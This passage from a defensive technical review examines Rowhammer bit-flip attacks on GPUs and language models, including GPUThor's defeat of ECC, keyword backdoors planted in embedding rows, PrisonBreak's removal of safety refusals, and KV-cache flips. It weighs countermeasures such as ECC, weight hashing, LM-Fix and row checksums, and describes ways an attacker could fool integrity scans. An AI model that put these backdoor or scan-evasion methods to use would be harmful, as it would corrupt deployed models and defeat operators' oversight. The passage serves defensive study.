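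On graphics cards, ECC at first appeared to be enough. With ECC off, *GPUHammer* produced eight flips across four memory banks of an A6000, each in a different row. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight could lower an image classifier's accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. SEC-DED corrects isolated flips like these, and the attack stopped working with ECC on. The paper left attacks designed to overcome ECC for later work.

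That later work, GPUThor, comes from the same group at the University of Toronto. The earlier attacks on graphics cards activated decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor directs far more of its activations at the rows that cause flips and still evades the chip's target row refresh. The researchers hammered four banks on each of four Ampere-generation workstation cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off.

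| Card | Flips per gigabyte | 16-byte blocks with two flips | Expected by chance | 16-byte blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 | 0 |

GPUHammer had found 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. The third column adds up to the 387 double-bit errors cited in most reports of the attack, and the last adds up to the two triple-bit errors. Both totals count errors found with ECC off that SEC-DED could not have corrected, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) presents them as errors that occurred with ECC on. Three of the four cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let the researchers switch ECC on.

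The column of chance values was calculated from the paper's counts. If *N* flips fall at random among *M* blocks, about *N*²/(2*M*) blocks receive two flips and *N*³/(6*M*²) receive three. The observed number of double flips is only slightly higher than this, so GPUThor seems to defeat ECC mainly by causing many flips, not by placing them close together. At GPUHammer's rate, the same formula gives about 0.0001 double flips in all 48 gigabytes of an A6000, which explains why ECC stopped that attack so completely. Protection can also fail quite suddenly as attacks improve, because ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips and a thousand times as many triple flips.

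Lin and colleagues then repeated the attack on the A6000 with ECC on. Four banks produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. On these cards, an uncorrectable error stops every program and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. The errors occurred about once an hour on average, and Lin and colleagues estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, a figure from a study of cloud hardware, the A6000 would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

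The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports lower figures of 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in one bank over a day, or a reset about every two hours. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) also reports a reset every two hours. The figures may differ because they come from different editions of the paper. Either rate is enough to disrupt a service.

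Taking over the machine is harder than crashing it. Like GPUBreach, GPUThor corrupts a page table to gain control of memory. With ECC off, this took about a minute on all four cards. With ECC on, finding a suitable set of flips without setting off an alarm took about four days on the A6000, and the final attack took less than two minutes. The delay helps a defender who uses the time.

The single silent corruption didn't crash anything, so the attacker could use it to take over the host computer even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were also usable, because the card keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one. That was enough time to gain full control of the host, but only with the IOMMU off. The researchers tested one card with a single tenant, so it is still unknown how well the attack would work on a busy card shared with other tenants.

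The Next Web reports that the exploit code is due for release on 15 November 2026. It was still private in early October, but the GPUBreach code the researchers built on is public. Operators should probably plan for attackers to have working code by the end of the year.

### NVIDIA's advice

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA said in a July 2025 notice that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News). This fairly described the evidence at the time.

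NVIDIA was more cautious in its August 2026 notice, which OSG, a consortium that pools computers for research, summarised for its members (OSG, 2026). NVIDIA still recommends switching on system-level ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, and OSG warns against treating ECC as a complete defence. A driver update alone does not fix the problem either. NVIDIA also recommends using data centre cards where security matters most, reviewing which users share a card, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets.

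Some evidence supports the preference for data centre cards. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A30, which has HBM2 memory, or on several newer workstation and server cards. However, they tested only one gigabyte of memory on each card, using patterns developed for the older GDDR6 cards. They point out that the A100 and later server cards still use SEC-DED, so three well-placed flips would silently corrupt data there too, but nobody has shown that an attacker can produce those flips on an A100.

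### What ECC does to a keyword backdoor

SEC-DED can repair one wrong bit per word. The smallest attack in the earlier table from *TrojBits* flips 90 bits within 64 bytes to plant a backdoor in XLNet. On a server with 64-bit code words, those bytes make up eight words, so each would contain about 11 wrong bits on average. On an A6000, with the layout that Lin and colleagues inferred, they make up four words with about 22 wrong bits each.

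The controller would very probably raise an alarm. For a 64-bit word, eight check bits give 256 possible results, of which one means "no error", 72 indicate a single wrong bit, and 183 indicate an uncorrectable error. If the attacker ignored the error-correcting code when choosing the flips, the result for each word is close to random, so each word has about a 29 per cent chance (73/256) of passing without an alarm. All eight words would pass only about once in 23,000 attempts.

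The margin is smaller on the graphics card. Four words with nine check bits each would all pass about once in 190 attempts, and four words with eight check bits each would all pass about once in 12. When all four pass, most of the planned changes would survive, because the controller would alter only one more bit in each word. An attacker who knew the exact code might also choose changes that satisfy its checks. These estimates are inferences from the structure of the codes, and nobody has published a test with a keyword backdoor.

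Even at the A5000's rate, about 0.02 flips per 64 bytes, hammering can't produce such a dense cluster. ECC matters more for backdoors that need a few scattered flips, such as OneFlip's single flip or the ten that Tol and colleagues used. With ECC on, the controller would correct each of these flips at every read. To make one persist, an attacker would need at least two more flips in the same code word, in a combination that the controller miscorrects. The A5000 had more than 94,000 flips in the four banks tested, but only two blocks had three flips. ECC therefore corrects nearly all the scattered flips that hammering can cause.

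A rare keyword creates one weakness, though this too is an inference. System-level ECC checks data only when something reads it, and a BERT classifier reads the embedding row for "cf" only when "cf" appears in the input, which may not happen for weeks. Until then, a flip in that row stays uncorrected and uncounted. More flips may accumulate in the same code word until ECC can no longer repair errors it could have corrected one at a time.

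This gives the attacker only a limited advantage, because the first text with the trigger makes the model read the row, and most accumulated errors would then crash the program instead of producing the chosen output. However, the defender gets no warning of the attack until the trigger arrives.

Memory scrubbing keeps single bit flips from accumulating. A scrubber reads all of memory at intervals, corrects any single flips and writes the corrected data back before more errors occur alongside them. Many servers offer this as a firmware setting, often called patrol scrubbing, and a full pass commonly takes about a day. It is unclear whether the GDDR6 workstation cards do anything similar.

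An operator could get part of the benefit with a small program that reads the whole embedding table every few minutes. BERT's 8-bit table is only about 23 megabytes, which an A6000 can read in less than a millisecond. The program has to read from DRAM, because reading from the processor's cache does not trigger the check. It would at least reveal errors, even if the card did not write the corrected values back. Models that also use the table to score the next word don't need this program, since they read every row at each step.

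ECC offers almost no protection once an attacker controls the page tables, because the controller computes matching check bits for whatever the attacker writes. A backdoor written this way would pass every later ECC check, however many bits it changed. In the GPUThor experiments, the one silent corruption opened this route. After an uncorrectable error, the card needs a reset, which wipes the weights from its memory, but an attacker who already controlled the host could alter the model file that the operator then reloads.

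### Running a machine with ECC on

On a machine with an NVIDIA card, the command-line tool nvidia-smi shows whether ECC is on and can turn it on or off. TechSpot notes that administrators can also check the setting through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's mainboard. The controller is preferable if an attacker might control the operating system.

Customers of cloud providers should check whether ECC is on. *GPUHammer* notes that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off, and ECC was off by default on the cards that Lin and colleagues rented, with no way to turn it on. An operator who can't enable ECC on a shared GDDR6 card should switch to another card or provider.

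Four kinds of record are worth collecting:

| Record | What a change means |
|---|---|
| Corrected errors | The controller found what looked like a single flip and repaired it, though a triple flip can count as one too |
| Uncorrectable errors | At least two bits in a code word were wrong |
| Row remappings | After an uncorrectable error, the card will replace the affected row with a spare at the next reset |
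| Remapping failures | A bank has used up its eight spare rows, and the card qualifies for replacement |

An occasional corrected error is normal, and a slow, steady series may come from an ageing chip, but hammering can cause errors much faster. On the A6000, GPUThor caused up to 1,501 flips an hour, and about a thousand flips for every block that had two. A careless attacker should therefore cause many corrected errors well before the first silent corruption. A patient attacker also leaves traces, because the four-day search relies on corrected errors to locate the weak cells. A sudden run of corrected errors, especially one that starts and stops with a particular tenant's jobs, is a reason to suspect an attack and begin the planned response.

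Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. At the A6000's rate that could happen within a few hours, so a daily check may show a modest, steady number during an attack. Alerts should respond to a rise within minutes, and a flat counter that is already in the thousands is not evidence of safety. Ordinary users can also read the counter, which helps an attacker.

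The driver records the location of uncorrectable errors, but the card does not log which bits it corrected, so an operator knows little about corrected errors except their rate and timing. Row remapping does not help with silent corruptions, because only uncorrectable errors trigger it. On the A6000, hammering caused a ninth uncorrectable error in one bank within 18 hours, which marked the card as defective. Returning such a card as an ordinary hardware failure without first checking who was using it would be a mistake.

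ECC on GDDR6 cards takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card, and slows some workloads by up to 10 per cent. The lost capacity hardly matters for a small classifier, but an operator whose large model only just fits on the card may have to use a shorter context or smaller batches. Still, these drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of correcting scattered flips, and an operator who shares a GDDR6 card with strangers has little reason to leave ECC off.

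## Checking that the weights in memory have not changed

Comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy of the model reveals any change, including one made through ordinary writes, which ECC accepts. This works well against keyword backdoors because it doesn't depend on the model misbehaving. However, the check has to run while the model is serving users and cover the weights the attacker changed. Many published methods fail to meet one of these requirements.

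### Checks when the model loads

The most common integrity check happens before the model runs. The publisher passes the model file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short digest (32 bytes for SHA-256), and signs the digest with a private key. The operator recomputes the digest from the downloaded file and checks it against the signature. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different digest.

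Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved this check to the GPU, which hashes the weights as they arrive in its memory. They report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, and that their method is up to 269 times faster than a CPU-based one. Sentry detects tampering on the publisher's site, on the network or on the operator's disk. Its threat model covers only changes made before the weights reach GPU memory, so the signature still looks valid if a bit flips afterwards.

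Attestation has a similar limit, because it describes the weights only at the moment of measurement. The hardware signs a statement about what a machine has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can verify it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, want to combine attestation with hashing on the graphics card. They list attestation as a future capability that depends on an Intel technology for extending a protected virtual machine to include the card.

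Operators still need to check the weights file when they load it, because every later check needs a trustworthy reference. The file's digest often can't serve as that reference, since the loading software may quantise the weights or rearrange them in memory. It seems safest to load and convert the verified file on a separate machine and compute the reference values there. An operator who computes them on the serving machine should do so immediately after loading, before an attacker has time to change the weights.

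### Checksums and hashes over blocks of weights

A running check can use a checksum, which is a short number computed from a block of data. Suppose a block holds four 8-bit weights, stored as the integers 5, 12, −3 and 7, and the checksum is their sum, 21. If the top bit of the first weight flips, 5 becomes −123 and the sum falls to −107, which reveals the change. But if the top bit of the third weight also flips, −3 becomes 125 and the total returns to 21, so a plain sum misses this pair of flips.

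Better checksums make such cancellations very unlikely. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), common in networks and file archives, detects any single-bit flip and misses a random change to a block about once in 4.3 billion times. It offers less protection against an attacker who can choose many bits freely, because the arithmetic is simple enough for the attacker to work out a change that leaves the CRC the same. Cryptographic hashes are designed to prevent this, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same SHA-256 digest.

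The checker can compute one digest for the whole model or one for each block. Separate digests show where a change occurred, and a graphics card can compute thousands of them at once. Gan and Ghodsi use a Merkle tree, among other methods. To build the tree, the checker hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the resulting digests in pairs until one remains. If that last digest matches the reference, the model is unchanged. Otherwise, the checker can follow the mismatches down the tree to the altered block.

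Two early systems, both from 2021, protect image classifiers in related ways. RADAR keeps a very short signature for each group of weights in a layer. HASHTAG saves time by keeping hashes only for the layers that seem most sensitive to flips. In *PRISONBREAK*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) object that detectors like RADAR add high overhead because they protect the entire model, while those like HASHTAG monitor only weights that matter for attacks on general accuracy.

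The second objection is especially serious for a keyword backdoor. The embedding row for "cf" has no effect on ordinary text, so a method that uses ordinary text to find sensitive weights would rank this row among the least important in the model and leave it unprotected, even though it holds the weights this attacker wants to change. This is an inference from how sensitivity rankings work, and no published test of HASHTAG seems to cover it.

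### Whether a full scan is too expensive

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) call scanning billions of weights "prohibitively expensive" but give no measurement. Their attack flipped 50 bits in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, and reduced its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 65.7 to 7.6 per cent. The answers remained fluent, with another language model rating their naturalness at 63 out of 100, down from 66. An operator who monitors outputs for gibberish would probably miss the attack, so a weight check would be particularly useful here.

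At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB. A server card that reads its memory at 2 TB per second can scan all of it in 8 milliseconds. The model reads nearly all its weights to generate each token, so one scan moves about as much data as generating one token. This ratio also holds on a slower device, because the scan and the model both slow down. For mixture-of-experts models, a full scan moves more data than generating a token, because they use only some of their weights for each token.

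The scan also has to compute the hash. Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing on a graphics card takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would be under 16 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 8B. That is optimistic, since just reading a gigabyte takes half a millisecond at 2 TB per second. For a more cautious estimate, suppose the best speed-up reported by Gan and Ghodsi applied to their slowest example, GPT2-XL. Hashing it would take about 0.1 seconds, or 15 milliseconds per gigabyte if its weights have 32 bits each. At that rate, Llama 3.1 8B would take about a quarter of a second.

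This is only a rough guide, because the best speed-up and the slowest example may not apply to the same case. Still, scanning once a minute would not be prohibitive. A quarter-second scan would use about 0.4 per cent of the card's time, or less than 0.03 per cent at the rate Spoczynski and Melara claim.

The claim is more reasonable if the check runs on the central processor. At the slowest speed that Gan and Ghodsi cite, hashing 16 GB would take about a minute, and the operator would first have to copy the weights from the graphics card to the processor. Xu and colleagues consider small edge devices, some of which may have little computing power to spare for hashing. But on a modern graphics card, hashing takes too little computation to justify leaving the weights unchecked.

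### LM-Fix: checking the model's output

An operator can check the weights without hashing them by running the model on a fixed test input and seeing whether it still computes exactly the same numbers. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for language models in *LM-Fix*.

Before deployment, LM-Fix runs a clean model on a test input, usually 200 tokens long, to generate one token. It stores reference data from the model's final numerical output, before the program picks the token. Once the model is in service, LM-Fix repeats the test either at regular intervals or after each response, before the user receives it. Any difference from the reference counts as a fault. The test can detect a change anywhere in the Transformer layers because a small error in one layer affects the numbers in all the later ones.

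When the output differs, LM-Fix first clears the processor's cache and repeats the test, in case the error was only in the cache. It then compares each layer's output with stored references to find the damaged layers. A layer's weights form a grid, and a wrong weight changes the output at the position matching its column. To find the row, LM-Fix rotates the grid by 90 degrees and repeats the comparison. The suspect weights are where the suspect rows and columns cross.

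The last step recovers the original values. LM-Fix stores the results of multiplying the clean weights by known test numbers. Once the wrong weights have been located, these results give linear equations that can be solved for the original values. LM-Fix treats each weight's bits as an integer so that rounding can't introduce new errors. It can repair up to 50 wrong weights per layer and needs extra memory equal to 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that it is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

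To test detection, they made 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten models. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Test tokens | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 600 | 97.0% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% |

The last column shows how much time is added by testing after every response, with responses of up to 200 tokens. Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits, where rounding can hide their effect, and they did not noticeably change perplexity. The detection rate was close to 100 per cent when several bits flipped together. Results were better for Phi 4 mini, an 8-bit model, than for Llama. At 200 tokens, the test found 99.8 per cent of single flips in Phi 4 mini and added 1.4 per cent to the time.

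Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested LM-Fix against PrisonBreak, an attack that makes a model answer harmful requests it has learned to refuse. Coalson and colleagues needed only 5 to 25 flips to carry out this attack, and it had success rates of 80 to 98 per cent on ten models. Tested on an 8-bit floating-point version of Llama 3.2 3B, LM-Fix detected the attack and repaired the model in every case, with 5, 10, 20 and 25 flips. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model and an attacker who did not try to avoid detection.

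Hashing the weights directly has some advantages over this method. It finds low-order flips as easily as high-order ones and seems to take a similar amount of time. For a single user, 4 per cent of a 200-token response is about the time needed to generate eight tokens, during which the card could read all the weights about eight times. Hashing the stored bits is also unaffected by the order in which graphics cards add numbers, which sometimes varies and can change the last bits of a result without any fault in memory. An operator comparing outputs exactly would have to run the test under the same conditions each time to avoid false alarms.

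### Why a test input can miss a keyword backdoor

A test input checks only the embedding rows of the tokens it contains. If the attacker has changed the row for "cf" and the test input does not include "cf", the comparison misses the change, however many bits were flipped. The backdoor stays hidden on ordinary text for the same reason. *LM-Fix* does not discuss the embedding table, so this weakness is an inference from how the model looks up tokens.

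Making the test input longer hardly helps. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so even 1,000 different test tokens cover less than 0.8 per cent of the rows. A defender can't add the trigger to the test because they don't know what it is.

The detection rates reported for LM-Fix do not show how well it detects flips in the input table, which contains about 6.5 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's weights. If the random flips had been spread evenly over the whole model, a test with 1,000 tokens could have found at most about 93.5 per cent of them, because the rest would have been in rows that it did not read. The reported figure is 98.1 per cent, so the experiment must have placed few or no flips in the input table. The results for PrisonBreak do not show this either, because that attack has to change weights that the model uses for many different requests.

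Some models do not have this gap because they also use the embedding table to score every candidate for the next token. In these models, a change to the row for "cf" changes that token's score even if "cf" was not in the input. The smaller Llama 3.2 models use one table for both purposes, but Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output tables.

Sharing is not enough, because the test also has to compare the complete list of scores, not only the chosen token or the internal numbers before the scoring step. Tahmasivand and colleagues say in one place that the compared output comes from the final Transformer layer, and in another that it comes from the final linear layer, which in most models is the scoring step. Only the linear layer's output would reveal the altered row. They also say the stored reference takes less than 1 KB, which is too small for either output in full, so their program presumably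 keeps a hash or a sample, and a sample could leave out the score for "cf".

The BERT and XLNet classifiers in the TrojBits study choose among a few labels and have no scores for words, so sharing can't help them. An operator could instead run a set of test inputs that together contain the whole vocabulary. BERT would need about 60 inputs of maximum length, few enough to run once an hour. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 129 inputs of 1,000 tokens each, which would use roughly 22 times the resources of one 200-token response.

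### One checksum for each row

It is simpler to check the embedding table directly, with one checksum per row. The table in Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 rows of 4,096 values, and each value takes up 2 bytes:

128,256 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 1.05 GB

A 4-byte CRC for each row requires

128,256 × 4 bytes = 0.5 MB

of storage. At 2 TB per second, the card can read the whole table in about half a millisecond. The checksums for BERT's much smaller table would take up about 0.12 MB. These figures follow from the size of the tables, and nobody seems to have published a test of this defence against a keyword backdoor.

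Every row gets the same protection, including rows that no customer has ever used. A mismatch also identifies the changed row, which a defender can translate into the keyword. The program should save the altered row before repairing anything, because it is the main evidence of the attack.

Repair is easy if the operator has a clean copy of the model. The program copies the original row, only 8 KB for Llama, back into place and checks it again. It doesn't need to keep LM-Fix's equations or other correction data in memory. Such data can be large. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, estimates that one check byte for every eight data bytes would add about 0.9 GB to an 8-bit model with 7 billion weights.

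Another way to save memory is to store the correction data inside the weights, as *SANAI* (2026) does. Its error-correcting code repairs flipped bits before the model uses the weights. A secret key determines how the weights are grouped, so neighbouring flips can fall into different groups, each with few enough errors to repair. In a test with random errors in a 7-billion-weight model, perplexity was 8.32 at an 8 per cent injection rate, compared with about a million without protection. However, the tests on language models applied the code to only 40 per cent of the weights. The code would help against a keyword backdoor only if the protected part included the embedding table.

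An operator who uses row checksums still needs to scan the rest of the model, because an attacker who can't fit enough flips into one row may spread them over other layers, as the attacks on image classifiers did. The operator can check those layers in larger blocks, since knowing the exact row is less useful there.

### The time between checks

A backdoor can work between periodic scans. If the program scans once a minute, an attacker who makes the last flip just after a scan has almost a minute to send the trigger. That is enough time to get a few offensive messages past a filter, but too little for a backdoor that is supposed to wait for weeks. Spoczynski and Melara use a 30-second interval in an example of runtime monitoring.

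Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between scans are also acceptable because Rowhammer is slow, citing about 30 hours per memory bank to find an effective flip on a graphics card. This argument is weak because most of that time goes into finding weak cells, which an attacker can do before the victim's weights occupy them. Once Hu and colleagues had a suitable flip, for example, they needed about a minute to take control of a card's memory. The interval should therefore depend on how much harm the backdoor could do before the next scan, not on how long the attacker takes to prepare.

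An attack that needs several separate flips gives the defender more chances to detect it. On an RTX A6000, Coalson and colleagues found only ten weak bits in eight memory banks, only two of them useful. They flipped one target bit, made the system move the model to the host's memory, and then steered another part of the model onto the same weak cell. By repeating this for up to 25 flips, they disabled the refusals of five models, with success rates of 69 to 91 per cent. A scan at any point after the first flip would have found a changed weight.

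PrisonBreak shows that swapping a model out of GPU memory and back in does not remove the flipped bits, because the system copies the altered weights to the host and later copies them back. Only a complete reload from a clean file removes the flips. Checking the weights after each swap would make sense, since the attack needs many swaps on this hardware.

For a backdoor in the embedding table, the operator can almost eliminate the time between checking a row and using it by checking each row when the model looks it up. A 200-token prompt uses at most 200 rows of Llama's table, or 1.6 MB, far less than a full scan reads. The altered row for "cf" might go unnoticed for weeks, but the program would check it when "cf" appeared in a prompt, before the model could use it. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to flip the bits in the very short time between the check and the lookup. This too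 is an untested inference. Someone would have to build the check into the lookup program, and the check should either read the row from DRAM or examine the same copy that the model then uses.

If the operator cannot check at every lookup, they can hold each response until a test has finished, as LM-Fix does. This works well for a classifier, which gives one short answer, but less well for a chatbot, because users usually see the text while the model is still writing it.

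### Protecting the reference values

An attacker who relies on hammering gains little from attacking the checksums. If a bit flips in a stored checksum, the row no longer matches it and the operator gets a false alarm. To hide a backdoor, the attacker would have to turn the stored checksum into the exact checksum of the altered row, which would require weak cells in all the right places and is even harder than planting the backdoor.

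An attacker who can write freely to the card's memory through its page tables can calculate the new checksum and write it over the old one. Keeping the reference values on another machine prevents this, and half a megabyte of checksums is small enough to send across a network after every scan. The values should come from a keyed hash of at least 16 bytes per row, because the attacker could also adjust a few unimportant bits of the row until a simple CRC matched. At 16 bytes per row, Llama's table would need about 2 MB.

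Even with a correct reference, the check can fail if it runs on a machine that the attacker controls. The attacker could keep a clean copy of the row, put it back just before each scan and restore the backdoor afterwards. They could also alter the checking program so that it always reads the clean copy. Scanning at random times makes the first method harder but doesn't prevent the second. A secret key offers little protection if the attacker can find it in memory.

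Attestation might eventually help, since it could show that the card is running the right checking program, but Spoczynski and Melara don't regard this as available yet. Attestation would also have to detect changes made to the program after it started, a difficulty it shares with signed model files.

Frequently reloading the weights from a verified file limits how long a backdoor lasts. Reloading a small classifier takes little time, but an attacker who still has access to the card can repeat the attack. If the attacker has reached the host computer, the file and the loading program may also be compromised. A passed integrity check is therefore strong evidence that direct hammering has not changed the weights, but an operator who suspects that someone controls the memory should move the model to a different machine before trusting any result.

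### Flips outside the weights

A check of the weights does not cover the temporary data a model keeps in memory. As a language model reads a text, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and value. The program stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

*CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that flips one bit in this cache. The attacker uses a public model with the same design to find positions where a flip pushes the answer towards a chosen label, and does not need the victim's weights or data. On five language models fine-tuned for multiple-choice questions or question classification, a single flip produced the chosen label in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Without the flip, accuracy was unchanged.

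An attack that flips bits in the model's cache needs no keyword, because the flip itself is the trigger. The attacker has to flip the right bit while the model is processing a request, and has to do it again for each new request. The cache entries disappear afterwards, and a scan of the weights cannot detect the attack because the weights never change. LM-Fix would probably miss it too, because its test input gets its own cache entries.

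The success rates come from changes made in software. The researchers reproduced one Rowhammer flip on an A6000, but they do not report hitting a chosen cache entry during a live request, which would be much harder. ECC would correct the single flip they assume. *CacheTrap* also suggests protecting the cache entries of the last few prompt tokens, since these have the most influence, but does not test this.

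Some cache entries last longer because they are reused across requests. Many services begin every prompt with the same instructions, and the serving program vLLM computes the entries for this text only once. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped single bits in such entries in software. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the altered answers almost always remained coherent, so a user would have no obvious reason to suspect an error. The damage didn't fade over 100 successive requests, because the program kept reusing the faulty entries.

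Their defence works much like a row checksum. The program computes a SHA-256 digest when it completes a block of shared entries and checks it each time a new request reuses the block. If the digest differs, the program discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. This caught all 120 flips in their test, with no false alarms in 3,000 requests and no measurable loss of speed.

The speed test used one request at a time on a machine whose processors share memory. On a separate graphics card, each check of a block would have to copy about 2.25 MB to the host, so the slowdown is likely to be larger. A flip can also occur after the check but before the card reads the block. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest hashing on the card itself to shorten this gap. They offered a patch to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

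The defence covers only shared blocks, whereas CacheTrap changes an entry near the end of a single user's prompt. Protecting those entries would require checking data that the model rereads for every token it generates, and nobody seems to have measured the overhead. This gap matters less for a keyword backdoor, because an attacker who wants a rare word to trigger the same output weeks later has to make a lasting change somewhere, most obviously in the weights.

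## Changing the model so that a few flips do less

An integrity check finds changed weights after the attack. An operator can also alter the model in advance, so that the planned flips do not produce the weights the attacker wanted or each flip has less effect. There is little evidence that this stops keyword backdoors. Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest three changes to the embedding table but give figures for only one, which left attack success above 60 per cent on two of three tasks. Most other methods protect different weights, and their inventors mainly tested whether the model kept working under attack, which is weak evidence about backdoors.

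### Replacing the rows of rare words

To plan a keyword backdoor, the attacker must know roughly what the trigger's embedding row contains. Al Ghanim and colleagues therefore overwrite the rows of rare words before deployment. The operator chooses the label an attacker would most want to avoid, such as "offensive" in a content filter, and gives each rare word the row of a word that strongly indicates that label. The model then treats a rare word such as "cf" much like an insult. If the attacker flips bits in that row, it should still resemble the row of an insult, and the filter should still classify the text as offensive.

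The researchers tested this on BERT:

| Task | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Flips, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 7.01% | 96.5% | 61.08% | 178 and 174 |
| OffensEval | 7.58% | 95% | 61.25% | 504 and 550 |
| AG's News | 6.72% | 94.03% | 24.25% | 346 and 301 |

The undefended figures for SST2 and AG's News differ slightly from those in the earlier table because the researchers used a different setting for their bit search. The defence clearly lowers the attack's success rate, especially on AG's News, but the rate remains far above the clean model's ordinary error rate. On OffensEval, about three in five offensive messages would still get past the filter, and a sender whose message was blocked could reword it and try again.

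It is also unclear how much the attacker knew in this test. The number of flips changed when the defence was on, so the bit search apparently used the new rows, at least in part. An attacker who knew the new rows exactly could train the trigger starting from them and might do better than the results in the table, while one who planned everything from the public model might do worse.

Overwriting the rare rows may also keep the attacker from exploiting memory deduplication, a benefit not discussed in the paper. Deduplication helps the attacker only if a page of the victim's table matches the public model bit for bit, and the overwritten rows break that match.

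Al Ghanim and colleagues report no clean accuracy for the defended models. This omission is serious because the defence deliberately makes the model misread some words. If the row for "mn" now holds an insult, a harmless message containing this token, such as one with the name "Mnassar", looks more offensive to the model than it should. A standard test set may contain too few such names to show the problem, so an operator would have to test on text chosen to include them.

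The problem gets worse if the defender tries to cover every likely trigger. Protecting against the trigger "mohammad" this way would require training the filter to classify a very common name as an insult, which no operator should accept.

The defender also has to choose one label to protect. If a filter favours "offensive" for any message with a rare word, attackers will find it harder to get abuse through, but probably easier to get innocent messages blocked, which some attackers would want. For a model that writes text, there is no short list of labels to choose from, and it isn't obvious what the replacement rows should contain.

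### Scrambling the embedding table

Al Ghanim and colleagues also suggest scrambling the embedding table so that the attacker changes the wrong word, but they describe the idea only briefly. The simplest version would shuffle the rows randomly and keep a list of each token's new position. The model would look up "cf" through this list and get the same numbers as before, so its output wouldn't change. For BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the list would take about 60 KB, and each lookup would need one extra read.

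An attacker who assumes the usual order flips bits where the row for "cf" used to be, which might now hold the row for "harbour". The attacker's texts containing "cf" then have no effect, but a customer who writes about a harbour may get a wrong answer because the model reads a damaged row. Al Ghanim and colleagues acknowledge this risk to innocent users and to the model's accuracy. Damage to a common word would be easier to notice than a working backdoor, but most words in the vocabulary are not very common.

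The attacker could try to find the damaged word by sending test sentences, each with a different token, until one gets the wrong label. About 30,000 queries would cover BERT's vocabulary, which is feasible on a service without strict limits. Even so, the flips probably wouldn't make a good backdoor. The attacker chose them for the bits in the row for "cf", and weak cells tend to flip in only one direction. If the attacker planned to turn a 0 into a 1, the row for "harbour" may already hold a 1 there, so nothing would change.

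Both the order of the rows and the table itself have to stay secret. Further training hardly changes the rows of rare words, so an attacker who could read the table would recognise the row for "cf" by its contents. Scrambling therefore protects only against someone who can flip bits but can't read the model's memory. An ordinary Rowhammer attacker can't read it, but one who has taken over a graphics card's page tables can. Reshuffling the rows each time the model loads would at least make an old leak of the order useless.

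These details are inferences from how lookups work, and Al Ghanim and colleagues say the method needs more investigation. The method still looks like the better of the two changes to the table, because it doesn't alter what the model computes on an undamaged machine.

### Using a larger vocabulary

The remaining suggestion is to use a model with a larger vocabulary. Al Ghanim and colleagues noticed that RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT with larger vocabularies, can resist changes to the rows of rare words. In a small experiment, they replaced a model's vocabulary with a larger one, and attack success "fluctuated significantly". Clean accuracy also dropped, because the model had been trained on text split by a different tokeniser.

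This experiment provides very little evidence about vocabulary size, because a model that receives the wrong tokens works badly on everything, including the trigger. A fair test would compare models trained from the start with vocabularies of different sizes, but nobody seems to have done this for keyword backdoors.

A larger vocabulary may also have the opposite effect, because it contains more tokens that rarely occur in training, and each gives the attacker another possible trigger whose row is easy to predict. Until someone studies the question properly, Al Ghanim and colleagues recommend tokenisers that use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of neighbouring symbols. Most operators choose a model for other reasons, and this evidence shouldn't change their choice.

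### Spreading out extreme activations

An attacker who can't fit enough flips into one embedding row may spread them over the model's linear layers, which hold most of its weights. A linear layer multiplies each number it receives, called an activation, by a weight and adds up the results. If a flip changes a weight, the error in the output is the change times the activation.

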